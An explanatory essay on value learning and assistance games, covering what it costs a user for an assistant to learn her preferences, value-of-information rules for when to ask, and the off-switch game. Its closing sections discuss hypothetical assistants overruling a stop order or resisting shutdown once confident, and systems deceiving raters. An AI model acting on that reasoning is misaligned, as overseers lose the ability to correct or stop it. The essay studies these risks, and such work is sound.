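# The costs to people of an AI learning what they value

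## What is value learning, and what does it ask of people?

Value learning is an approach to building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system uses evidence to infer what people want, instead of pursuing a goal that its designers fixed in advance. The evidence comes from people's answers to questions, their behavior while the system observes them, and their reactions when it tries something out. Good evidence can prevent dangerous mistakes, but collecting it takes people's time and exposes private facts about them. It can also change what they want or make them test subjects without their agreement.

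The *Value Learning* wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum for AI safety research, credits the idea in its present form to Daniel Dewey, who suggested in 2011 that designers give an agent a pool of possible goals, with a probability for each, rather than one goal up front.

### What goes wrong with a fixed goal

Suppose an AI assistant works for one person, an office manager named Nadia. It reads her email, keeps her calendar, orders supplies and books her travel. Its developers give it the fixed goal of leaving no message unanswered at the end of the day. The assistant could meet that goal by deleting every message, or by replying "yes" to all of them. The goal omits nearly everything Nadia cares about in her correspondence, and a system that pursues it has no reason to protect what it omits.

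*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives two older examples. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A vacuum robot in a well-known textbook earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up over and over.

A designer can add the missing conditions, such as no deleting and no automatic yes, but Soares (2015) argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that this kind of patching fails for a very capable system. Each patch closes one route, but the system keeps searching for the highest score on the same faulty goal and may find a route that nobody imagined. His main example is a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer, whose stated goal doesn't rule out kidnapping people as test subjects. Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in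 Artificial Intelligence* that progress in AI makes the error more serious, because people use more capable systems where more is at stake, and because such systems exploit the gap between the stated goal and the intended one more effectively. Fixed goals work well in chess, where a designer can write down everything that matters, but an inbox is already too complicated for that.

### Many candidate goals, each with a probability

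A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. In value learning, the assistant doesn't know Nadia's reward function. It considers many candidates, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in.

Suppose the assistant has to book a flight for Nadia and considers only two possibilities, that she cares mostly about price or that she cares mostly about being home by evening. It starts at 50% for each, then sees her turn down a cheap late flight for a more expensive early one. Someone who cared mostly about price might do that 10% of the time, and someone who cared mostly about being home by evening might do it 80% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure, which gives 0.05 and 0.40, and rescales the results to add up to one. The assistant now puts about 11% on price and 89% on evenings.

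Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, write the same step for an assistant that converses in ordinary language:

b_t(θ) ∝ b_{t−1}(θ) · π(a_t | s_{t−1}, θ)

Here θ (theta) is a candidate account of what the user wants, b is the assistant's belief in it, and π is the probability that a user with those wants would take the observed action a in situation s. Nobody can list every θ for a real person, so the assistant works with a small set of hypotheses that a language model proposes and scores.

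The weak point is π, because "one time in ten" is an assumption about how people act on what they want. Nadia may have taken the early flight because her employer insisted on it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (Chan, 2026) makes the general point that any behaviour can be explained by a preference pursued rationally, a bias, or a mixture of the two. Researchers usually assume that people choose better actions more often, with some noise. If that assumption is badly wrong, further observation makes the assistant more confident but not more accurate. This is one reason to want other kinds of evidence, such as a person's direct answer to a question.

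### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, condensed the approach into three principles in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats them. In paraphrase:

1. The machine has a single objective, the fullest possible satisfaction of human preferences.
2. At the start it does not know what those preferences are.
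3. Human behaviour is the final source of evidence about them.

"Behaviour" here includes answering a question, buying something, complaining and reaching for the off switch.

The second principle matters only in combination with the third. If a machine could never get more evidence about people's preferences, it could average over its candidate sets of preferences and treat the average as a fixed goal, so its uncertainty would make no difference. If it can get more evidence, it has a reason to seek it. The "off-switch game" shows that, under certain assumptions, it also has a reason to let people shut it down. Russell therefore sees the main difference between the old kind of AI and the new as the flow of preference information from people to machines while the machines are running, and the costs to people arise from this flow.

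### The assistance game

The assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, formalises the three principles. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. A robot that naively adopts that function as its own will imitate the person. On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described such a robot, which watches someone's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. The person wants a robot that makes the coffee while she washes.

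The game has two players, a person and a machine. The starting state of the world and the person's θ are drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, both act, and each sees what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, r(s, h, m; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action h, the machine's action m and θ. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward.

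Assistance games differ from the usual way of training AI assistants because the person and the machine share a payoff. In the usual method, human raters score responses and the system learns to produce responses that score well. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that this can reward deception, because a response can fool a rater, and that training for highly rated single replies discourages clarifying questions. In an assistance game, the machine's score depends on what the person actually wants, whatever she says about the result, so the machine can raise its score a lot by asking her questions but not by misleading her.

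The person has a reason to teach the assistant, but teaching already means giving up something she values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example about office supplies. Suppose Nadia is the person in their example, and a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. She makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The assistant sees her choice and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The assistant would infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the assistant then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. In the best joint strategy she accepts the small loss, so someone who knows that a machine is learning from her acts partly to teach it.

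It is unclear how far any of this describes real products. Chan, who worked on assistance games as a student, writes that the games were too hard to apply to large models, and that by 2022 the field had settled on a cruder method, training on people's stated preferences, with no person acting alongside the machine. He also finds it odd to assume that people know their own reward functions, since few can tell whether they like durian before they have tried it. Research on the games continues. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, study versions that a person and an assistant play over many rounds. Hadfield-Menell himself calls the games first of all a tool for analysis. They are useful here because they include the person in the model, so a cost to her lowers the machine's score.

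### Asking, observing and experimenting

A machine can learn what someone values in three ways, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate with a robot learning to make coffee. The robot can watch a person make it, ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup itself, even if its first attempts are bad. Nadia's assistant has the same three options for learning whether she minds early meetings.

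The assistant can ask Nadia what she prefers. A query is any request to a person for information about her preferences, including a request for approval. When the assistant asks, Nadia knows what she is disclosing and can decline to answer. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, treats a clarifying question about missing information as generally supportive of the user's agency. But each query takes Nadia time and effort to read, think about and answer. One question about meetings is trivial, but forty a day about meetings, flights and the tone of her emails would take up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

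The assistant can also learn by observing Nadia. After three months with access to her calendar and inbox, it finds that she turns down eight o'clock meetings on Tuesdays because of a weekly clinic appointment. This takes none of her time, but she loses privacy, because the assistant and anyone who gains access to its records now have a fact that she had kept from her colleagues. She may not know that the assistant has it.

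The remaining option is to experiment. The assistant books Nadia's meetings at eight for two weeks and at ten for the next two, then compares how often she reschedules. This can reveal things she could not have told it, because she had never tried the alternative. Her cost is exposure to tests, meaning the worse outcomes she bears, perhaps without her agreement, because the assistant acted to learn. A bad fortnight of meetings is a mild case, but similar trials with her medication or savings would be more serious.

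Any of these methods can also change Nadia's preferences, which is the fourth cost. Asking her about early meetings may give her an objection she never had, and two weeks of early meetings may get her used to the hour. Russell warns against giving AI systems an incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and he argues that the algorithms that choose content on social media already make users' clicks more predictable.

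This cost fits the theory least well. In the original assistance game, the person's preferences, written θ, never change. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let them change from round to round, but their guarantees hold only if the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. They prove that when preferences can depend on what happened in earlier rounds, there are basic limits on how well any assistant can learn to help.

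### Assistants that already do this

Nadia's assistant is similar to products that people could use in late 2026. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes personal agents such as OpenClaw, Hermes and Gemini Spark, which read email, shop and run errands for their users. In October, *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) reported that Meta's assistant Muse was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch, but that most people still had no idea what to do with such tools.

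Many of these systems also have memory, which Rijo (2026) defines in *Agent memory* as storage that lets an agent keep facts, preferences and past actions from one session to the next. OpenAI's ChatGPT retains details about its users and what they look up, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code takes notes on users' preferences and feedback, according to Hornstein in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. An assistant can gather the same evidence, and impose the same costs, without playing a formal assistance game.

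### Why the costs belong inside the problem

Nadia has preferences about her meetings and her flights. She also has preferences about how an assistant learns them. She dislikes interruptions on deadline days, and she would rather nobody read her messages to her sister. By Russell's first principle, these preferences count like any others. An assistant that pursued accurate knowledge of her wishes and ignored how the learning affected her would repeat the inbox error, this time with accuracy as the fixed goal.

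Ignoring the burden on people can also make the system less safe. Soares imagines a learner that spends its first week asking its programmers about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. The programmers lose interest long before it reaches the important question of whether the happy-looking, human-shaped things it might produce need brains.

The simplest way to account for the cost to the user is to subtract it from the benefit. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define the reward that user and assistant share as G − C, where G is how well the outcome fits what the user wanted and C is what the exchange cost her, including reading questions, writing answers and receiving a wrong action. The part of C that comes from being asked questions is the query cost. It is in the same units as G, so an assistant can weigh a question against the improvement it expects from the answer.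 *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) uses a simpler score, which is accuracy minus a penalty for each clarifying question and another for each word of the answer. OpenAI describes a similar trade-off in a rule for its own models, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces. It warns that trivial questions may waste the user's "time and cognitive bandwidth", while a wrong assumption may lead to something hard to reverse, such as a payment.

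All of these count Nadia's time, but none has a separate term for what she reveals, so an assistant that is penalized for every question but not for opening her emails will tend to open more of them. The penalty for taking her time is also harder to set than the formula suggests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user configure C and assume that the assistant knows it. But Nadia has less patience an hour before a deadline than on a quiet Friday, so the assistant also has to learn how much a question burdens her at the time, and it can do so only by asking, watching or trying.

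## When is a question worth asking?

An assistant should ask a question when it expects the answer to improve its decision by more than the query cost, c, which is the cost of the question to the person. Decision theorists worked out how to calculate this expected improvement in the 1960s and called it the value of information. We assume for now that the assistant knows c.

### Calculating the value of an answer

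Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for AI agents built on language models. It has four steps.

1. Find the best the assistant can do now. Its belief b gives a probability to each account θ of what the person wants, and U(θ, a) is the utility of action a if θ is true. The expected utility of an action is EU(a | b) = Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), summed over every θ. The best available action is worth V(b) = max EU(a | b).
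2. Find the best it could do after each possible answer. An answer y to a question q changes the belief to b_y, and the best action is then worth V(b_y). Weighting each answer by its probability gives V_post(b, q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y).
3. Take the difference: VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b). This is the value of information.
4. Subtract c. If the result is positive for at least one question, the assistant asks the question with the highest result. Otherwise it acts.

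Suppose Nadia tells her assistant to clear out an old project folder, and the assistant is 90% sure that she wants the files deleted. Deleting them is worth +1 if she does. If she doesn't, it is worth −20, because there is no backup. Keeping them is worth 0.

If the assistant deletes the files without asking, it can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so it does better to keep them and get 0. If it asks, and Nadia's answer is certain to be right, then nine times out of ten she says yes, and it deletes the files and gains 1. Otherwise she says no, and it keeps them and gets 0. The average is 0.9, compared with 0 without asking, so the answer is worth 0.9.

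If the loss from a wrong deletion is only 1, perhaps because the files go to a recycle bin, deleting without asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A perfect answer still brings the average to 0.9, but now adds only 0.1. If the loss is 20 again but the assistant is 99.9% sure, deleting is worth 0.999 − 0.02 = 0.979, and a perfect answer adds 0.02.

| Confidence that Nadia wants deletion | Loss if wrong | Best result without asking | Average with a perfect answer | Value of the answer | Ask at c = 0.05? | Ask at c = 0.2? |
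|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 0 (keep) | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 1 | 0.8 (delete) | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| 99.9% | 20 | 0.979 (delete) | 0.999 | 0.02 | No | No |

These values are upper limits, since a hasty or mistaken answer is worth less than a perfect one.

Before the assistant subtracts c, the value of an answer is never negative, even when the answer is bad news. In the last row, the assistant expects 0.979 before asking and ends up with 0 if Nadia says no, which can look like a loss. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues), which presents an earlier version of the same ask-or-act rule, handles this by using the answer to evaluate both the old plan and the new one. Once Nadia has said no, the old plan of deleting is worth −20 and the new plan of keeping is worth 0, so her answer gained 20. She gives that answer one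 time in a thousand, so the question is again worth 0.02.

The example also shows why a fixed confidence threshold is a poor rule. Suppose c is 0.05. When there is no backup and a wrong deletion costs 20, the question is worth asking at any confidence between 5% and 99.75%. When the file goes to the recycle bin and a wrong deletion costs 1, the range is 5% to 95%. An assistant that always acts once it is 95% sure therefore has the right upper limit for the recycle bin, but it deletes far too readily when there is no backup. If c rises to 0.2, the upper limit falls to 99% with no backup and 80% with the recycle bin.

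People seem to follow a rough version of this rule with each other. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, gave 125 people scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When the customer's taste was unclear, people tended to recite the list if it was short, but more often asked what the customer was after if it was long. In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to act or to ask when, for example, a friend wanted a pot from the cabinet. They were much more inclined to ask if there were two cabinets instead of one, but a third cabinet made no further difference, although it makes a wrong guess more likely. They were also more inclined to ask when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, but this effect was smaller.

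### Value is not the same as information

Many systems choose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty, usually measured in bits. A yes-or-no question yields one bit when both answers are equally likely. The file question therefore yields the most information when the assistant is 50% sure that Nadia wants the files deleted, but with a loss of 20, the answer is then worth only 0.5. At 90%, the question yields about 0.47 bits, but the answer is worth 0.9. The answer is worth more because the assistant would keep the files if it didn't ask, and Nadia is now more likely to want them deleted.

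The two measures can also rank questions differently. Suppose the assistant can ask either the file question, whose answer it is 90% confident of, or which of two equally likely names Nadia prefers for a new folder. The wrong name would cost her 0.01. The name question yields one bit of information and is worth 0.005, while the file question yields half as much information but is worth 180 times as much. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves, with a similar two-part example, that choosing by information gain can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value.

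Value learning wastes questions when it pins down details of a reward function that don't affect behaviour. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that many reward functions lead to the same actions, and propose learning only enough to distinguish those that lead to different ones. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a learner that seeks exact values for situations it already knows to avoid. A researcher studying human preferences might want those values, but Nadia would gain nothing from answering the questions.

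Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared three versions of an assistant that answers ambiguous questions. One chose its clarifying questions by value, one chose them by information gain, and one asked until its uncertainty fell below a set level. With the model GPT-5.4-mini, the two versions guided by uncertainty were about as accurate as the one guided by value, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

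Even a question that bears on the decision has value only if the assistant uses the answer. The standard calculation assumes that it will choose the best action once it has the answer. *CLEAT* (2026) instead estimates how much a question helps a particular agent that is still in training, compared with letting that agent carry on and ask any questions it would have asked anyway. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions. A request for approval can therefore be worthwhile even when the assistant is sure Nadia will say yes, because her yes allows it to do something it otherwise couldn't.

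### Easy questions and when to stop

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses information gain to make a robot's questions easier to answer. The robot shows a person two ways of doing a task and asks which she prefers. Suppose it is learning how fast she wants it to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be her favourite. If it picks a question that rules out the most candidates, it will split the range in half, so it might ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. She can't tell the difference, so her answer is close to random.

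*Asking Easy Questions* shows that the information gain of a question equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty in giving it. If Nadia would pick either option half the time whatever her preferences, both terms are one bit and the robot learns nothing. If the robot can't predict her answer but she is sure of it, the robot learns the full bit. The best questions are therefore ones where the robot is unsure of the answer and the person is not. Volume removal, the main rival method at the time, didn't account for the person's uncertainty, so it gave a question with two identical options the highest possible score.

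The researchers tested both methods with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. Making the questions easier for people also improved the learning here, because people give fewer wrong answers to easy questions. But the robot uses a model of how people choose to predict which questions will be easy, so its predictions are only as good as that model.

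The same paper gives a stopping rule. Each question has a cost, which can depend on how long it takes to answer or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The robot finds the question with the highest information gain minus cost and stops if that figure is negative. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is optimal for their objective. Each answer leaves less for later answers to reveal, so if the best single question isn't worth its cost, no series of questions is either. Because the objective measures gains in information, someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of Nadia's time is worth.

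A later paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), proves that a robot gains the most information if it collects people's demonstrations first and asks questions afterwards. Because the robot can choose its questions but not what the demonstrations show, it can use the questions to ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear. For Nadia's assistant, this would mean learning what it can from her past behaviour before interrupting her, which would save her time but reduce her privacy somewhat.

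### Looking more than one question ahead

The stopping proof doesn't apply to the value of information, because two answers can be worth a lot together even if each is worth nothing alone. Suppose Nadia wants the files deleted only if neither she nor the finance team still needs them. The assistant is 90% sure that she doesn't need them and, independently, 90% sure that the finance team doesn't. If it asks about one and learns that the files aren't needed, it is still only 90% sure about the other, so with a loss of 20 it keeps the files, as it would have without asking. Either answer alone is therefore worth 0. The two answers together are worth 0.81, the probability that both confirm the files aren't needed and the assistant can delete them. An assistant that considers only the value of the next answer would ask neither question, even if answering took only a moment.

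*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), which dates from a 2016 workshop, is an early study of a version of this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent sees a reward after each action and learns to get more of it. In the paper's model, the agent sees the reward only if it pays a query cost c, and it tries to maximize its total reward minus its total query costs. One example is a clinical trial, where learning how well a treatment worked requires expensive medical tests.

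In the simplest version, the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options with unknown average payoffs, and can observe a payoff only by making a query, which has a cost. The best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. The agent learns nothing from a step without a query and has less time left to use what it might learn, so a query that wasn't worth its cost earlier won't become worth it later. Working out when to stop is hard. One more query rarely changes which option looks best, so a calculation that looks one step ahead puts its value near zero, and the agent stops too early. An exact calculation over all the remaining steps takes far too long. Krueger and colleagues proposed a shortcut in which the agent estimates how many queries in a row it would take to change which option looks best, and queries only if their total cost is small compared with what it stands to lose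 by settling now.

They also considered agents that move through a series of situations, and noted that some queries are never worth making. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so a player gains nothing by asking how good that position is. In a test environment where most situations were unavoidable, methods that estimated the value of information did better than the alternatives because they avoided asking about those situations. In another environment, the same methods made too many queries and did worse overall.

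### Tests with AI agents

Like Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, Dong and colleagues use a language model to estimate how likely each possible account of the user's wishes is. The model also predicts how a person with those wishes would answer a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question, and revises the probabilities of the accounts for each possible answer. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and repeats the process until no question has a positive net value.

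They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains:

- guessing an animal from a list of 100, with a reward of 1 for the right answer
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases, with a reward of 10
- predicting which of three flights a user would choose, based on five earlier choices
- shopping online from requests that the researchers had made vague, such as "buy a t-shirt"

The researchers compared the value-of-information method with four alternatives: asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions without any tuning, even though the researchers tuned the fixed numbers and thresholds for each task.

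In one pair of games, both with c at 0.05, the stakes changed the agent's behaviour. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions, at 55% confidence, and guessed correctly. A 90% threshold would have kept it asking until question 17. In the diagnosis game, the same threshold would have stopped it after nine questions with the wrong disease, but the agent kept asking until question 13 and changed its answer.

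The method did worse when each question carried a larger penalty (c). In the two guessing games with Gemini, its largest lead over the best alternative was 1.36 points, at c = 0.05. At 0.10 it fell behind, with 1.38 points against 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. If its estimates are right, an agent that asks only when it expects a net gain shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks. So unless the result was due to chance, the method probably overestimated how much the answers would help. The researchers did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

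Simulated users answered the questions in these tests, and the researchers assumed the values of c instead of measuring them. They also used the same c for every question in a conversation, although people may tire as the questions continue. The choice of c matters a great deal. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 in the flight task reduced the GPT-4.1 agent's average from 1.5 questions to 0.8, and its score before costs from 0.36 to 0.29. Researchers can measure at least the time part of c. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated from experiments with people that labelling a word takes about 4.4 seconds and ranking four words about 17.3, and they chose questions by information gained per second.

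Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who also relied on simulated users, add the option of acting first and letting the user correct the result. If corrections take little effort, the assistant gets much the same information without asking. When they allowed corrections in a test with a small model, their assistant asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer clarifications in total (questions plus corrections) than any other method they tried. This option suits drafting an email or moving a file to the recycle bin, but not permanently deleting a file, which a correction can't undo.

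In the same study, models didn't work out when to ask just by thinking for longer. Reasoning models set to use more effort asked fewer clarifying questions, and their accuracy didn't improve consistently. They seemed to spend the extra reasoning on composing a better answer, and little of it on whether to ask.

### Preferences that an assistant can reuse

All of these calculations value an answer by its effect on one task, but an assistant with memory can use the same answer many times. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, give the example of a seat preference that costs 0.15 to ask about and improves each flight booking by 0.05. Asking loses 0.10 on any single booking, so an assistant that considers only the current task never asks, however often Nadia flies. Over four bookings, the answer adds 0.20, a net gain of 0.05. Asking is worthwhile when the expected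 number of uses is greater than the cost of asking divided by the gain per use, which is three in this example.

To find out how common such preferences are, they built a test with simulated users, each with 27 attributes and a series of up to 20 tasks such as booking travel, shopping and scheduling meetings. Over 20 tasks, 34.4% of the unknown preferences that were worth asking about, and that the assistant was able to ask about, were worth it only because the answers could be reused in later tasks. An assistant that judged each question by its value to the current task learned 5.1% of that group, and one that also counted future tasks learned 80.3%.

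The forward-looking assistant asked too often. As a benchmark, the researchers calculated the best possible choices for an assistant that already knew every answer and every future task, and it asked about only 44.9% of these preferences. The forward-looking assistant's overall advantage was modest. Over ten tasks, its net utility (task results minus penalties for asking and disclosure) was 6.755, against 6.664 for the assistant that considered only the current task, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Over 20 tasks, among users who had at least one preference of this kind, the lead was 0.263 and significant. Asking about everything gave a net utility of 4.918, well below the 6.289 for asking nothing.

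Wang and colleagues' method has a separate term for disclosure risk, the expected harm to a person from a private fact being revealed, stored or inferred. The assistant subtracts one penalty for the effort of answering and another that depends on how sensitive the fact is. The researchers set both penalties in advance, so these too are assumptions. They then removed each term in turn to see its effect.

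Without the penalty for effort, the assistant asked 1.79 times as many questions. Its task results improved slightly, but net utility fell by 0.257. Without the penalty for disclosure, the average disclosure risk per user rose by more than half, from 0.058 to 0.092, while task results changed by only 0.007. A developer who measured only task results would have had no sign of the added risk. The whole increase came from less sensitive facts, because the simulated users refused every request for highly sensitive information in all versions of the test.

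## How much safety does asking buy?

An assistant that checks with Nadia before it deletes a folder gives her a chance to stop it. The value of information therefore bears on the larger question of whether a machine has any reason to let people stop it.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason. Their machine is considering an action that is worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can do one of three things:

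- act at once and bypass the person, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the machine off

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over the machine's beliefs. Without her decision, the best the machine can expect is max(E[U], 0). Its gain from waiting is the difference:

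E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is again the value of information, so it is never negative. Here, the person says no by using the off switch. The value is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

Suppose the machine estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4. If the machine waits, it gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, an average of 8, so waiting gains 4. If the chances are 99% and 1%, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so waiting gains only 0.2.

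The original game assigns no cost to the person's attention, so the machine waits in both cases, and it would still wait if it were 99.9999% sure. With a query cost c, it waits only when the gain from waiting exceeds c. If c is 0.5, waiting is still better by 3.5 in the first case, but it is worse by 0.3 in the second, so there the machine acts without her. At this cost, it consults her only when its confidence is between 5% and 97.5%. With any cost above zero, the machine stops asking once it is confident enough.

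In the game, acting without asking and disabling the switch are the same move, but a designer can separate them. The cost c covers the time Nadia spends reading and answering questions. A stop button takes almost none of her time until she uses it, so an assistant that is too confident to ask can still leave the button working. The button protects her only if she notices the mistake in time, so it can't save a file that is deleted in a second.

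Real people also press the wrong button. If the person in the example decides wrongly one time in twenty, waiting still gains 3.4 at odds of 80 to 20. At 99 to 1 it loses 0.3 even if her attention is free, because she is more likely to block a good action than to catch a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. For a machine whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the gain from waiting is

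σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows an action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's true value, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting therefore gains more when the machine is uncertain and the person can tell good actions from bad ones, and less when the machine's best guess is strongly for or against the action and she often overrules it.

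*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the person first communicates her preferences and the machine uses her message to estimate U. If her rationality is limited, the machine leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about U.

Designers can't solve this by making a machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

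### When the machine is too sure

All of these results use the machine's own probabilities, which may be wrong. In the example of the folder with no backup, a correct deletion is worth 1, a wrong one −20 and a question −0.05. Suppose the assistant is 99.9% sure that Nadia wants the files deleted, when the evidence justifies only 90%. It calculates that her answer is worth 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 lost by asking, so it deletes the files without asking. At 90%, the expected value of doing that is −1.1, while asking first would have been worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, so Nadia is worse off by 1.95 in expectation.

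Overconfidence does 65 times as much harm here as underconfidence. If the assistant is 90% sure when it should be 99.9% sure, it asks a question with a burden of 0.05 and a benefit of 0.02, for a net loss of 0.03.

A system that may be overconfident has reason to ask more often than its own estimate would justify. Suppose it is 99.9% confident, and its developers think that figure is probably right but that the true one might be 90%. Asking is then better on average if the chance of that error is more than about 1.5%. Few developers could rule out such an error, given how uneven the models' probabilities were in the tests by Dong and colleagues. A perfectly calibrated system would not need this margin, because its probabilities would already account for its mistakes.

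The margin depends on the stakes. For a file that goes to the recycle bin, where a wrong deletion loses 1, the same overconfidence loses only 0.05. A rule to ask more about everything would use up Nadia's patience on decisions like that one. She might start approving requests without reading them, which would make her answers less useful on high-stakes decisions.

### A learner with nothing left to ask

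Extra questions help only if the machine can interpret the answers. Suppose Nadia has a legal duty to keep certain records, but her assistant's model of her preferences cannot represent legal duties. After years of watching her delete old files, the assistant is 99.99% sure that she wants these deleted. She tells it to stop. If it assumes that 1% of her instructions are mistaken, Bayes' rule raises the probability that deletion is wrong from 0.01% to about 1%. The assistant still values deletion at about 0.8, so its calculation favours overruling her.

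*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that a shutdown request is a credible signal, which should raise an agent's estimate of the chance of rare catastrophes. On this view, an agent that cares about people's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to disobeying them. The example partly supports this, since Nadia's order made the assistant judge the bad outcome almost a hundred times as probable. An assistant that had started out 99% confident of avoiding that outcome would have dropped to 50% and stopped. Her order failed because the assistant had almost ruled out the danger before she spoke.

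On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell described experiments with a repeated off-switch game. In each round, a person told a machine which of ten actions to take, and the machine could obey or choose another. The machine did better by using its own judgement than by always obeying when its model included everything that mattered to the person. If the model left out things that mattered, the machine could become confidently wrong, and if enough was missing, it could disobey in the first round. Including irrelevant features did little harm, because the machine eventually ruled them out. Hadfield-Menell concluded that designers who aren't sure they have identified the relevant features should want plain obedience, at least for a long initial period.

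Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes the difficulty further with the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, explains it with a machine that wants to make either paperclips or staples in whatever colour people prefer. The machine is unsure about the details, so when people try to switch it off, it has some reason to let them, because they know things that it doesn't. But it would do better to stay on, find out what they know and act on it. Once it has learned everything it can, their attempts to stop it give it no new information. If its rule for interpreting the evidence was wrong, it will then pursue the wrong goal, and uncertainty will no longer give it a reason to stop. Because it can foresee this,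 it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

The original off-switch result doesn't rule this out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about U. If there were other sources, the machine might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and only then decide whether to act.

Russell replied that a well-designed machine starts with a broad range of possibilities and narrows it gradually, so it should never become certain of something badly wrong. While it can still learn, he said, it will act cautiously and ask permission. He also argued that staying on to keep observing is an action people might object to, for instance if the machine is using scarce resources, so the off-switch argument applies to it too. Finally, he said that if the machine ends up with a goal that gives people 99.9% of what they could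 have had, they are still probably far better off than without it.

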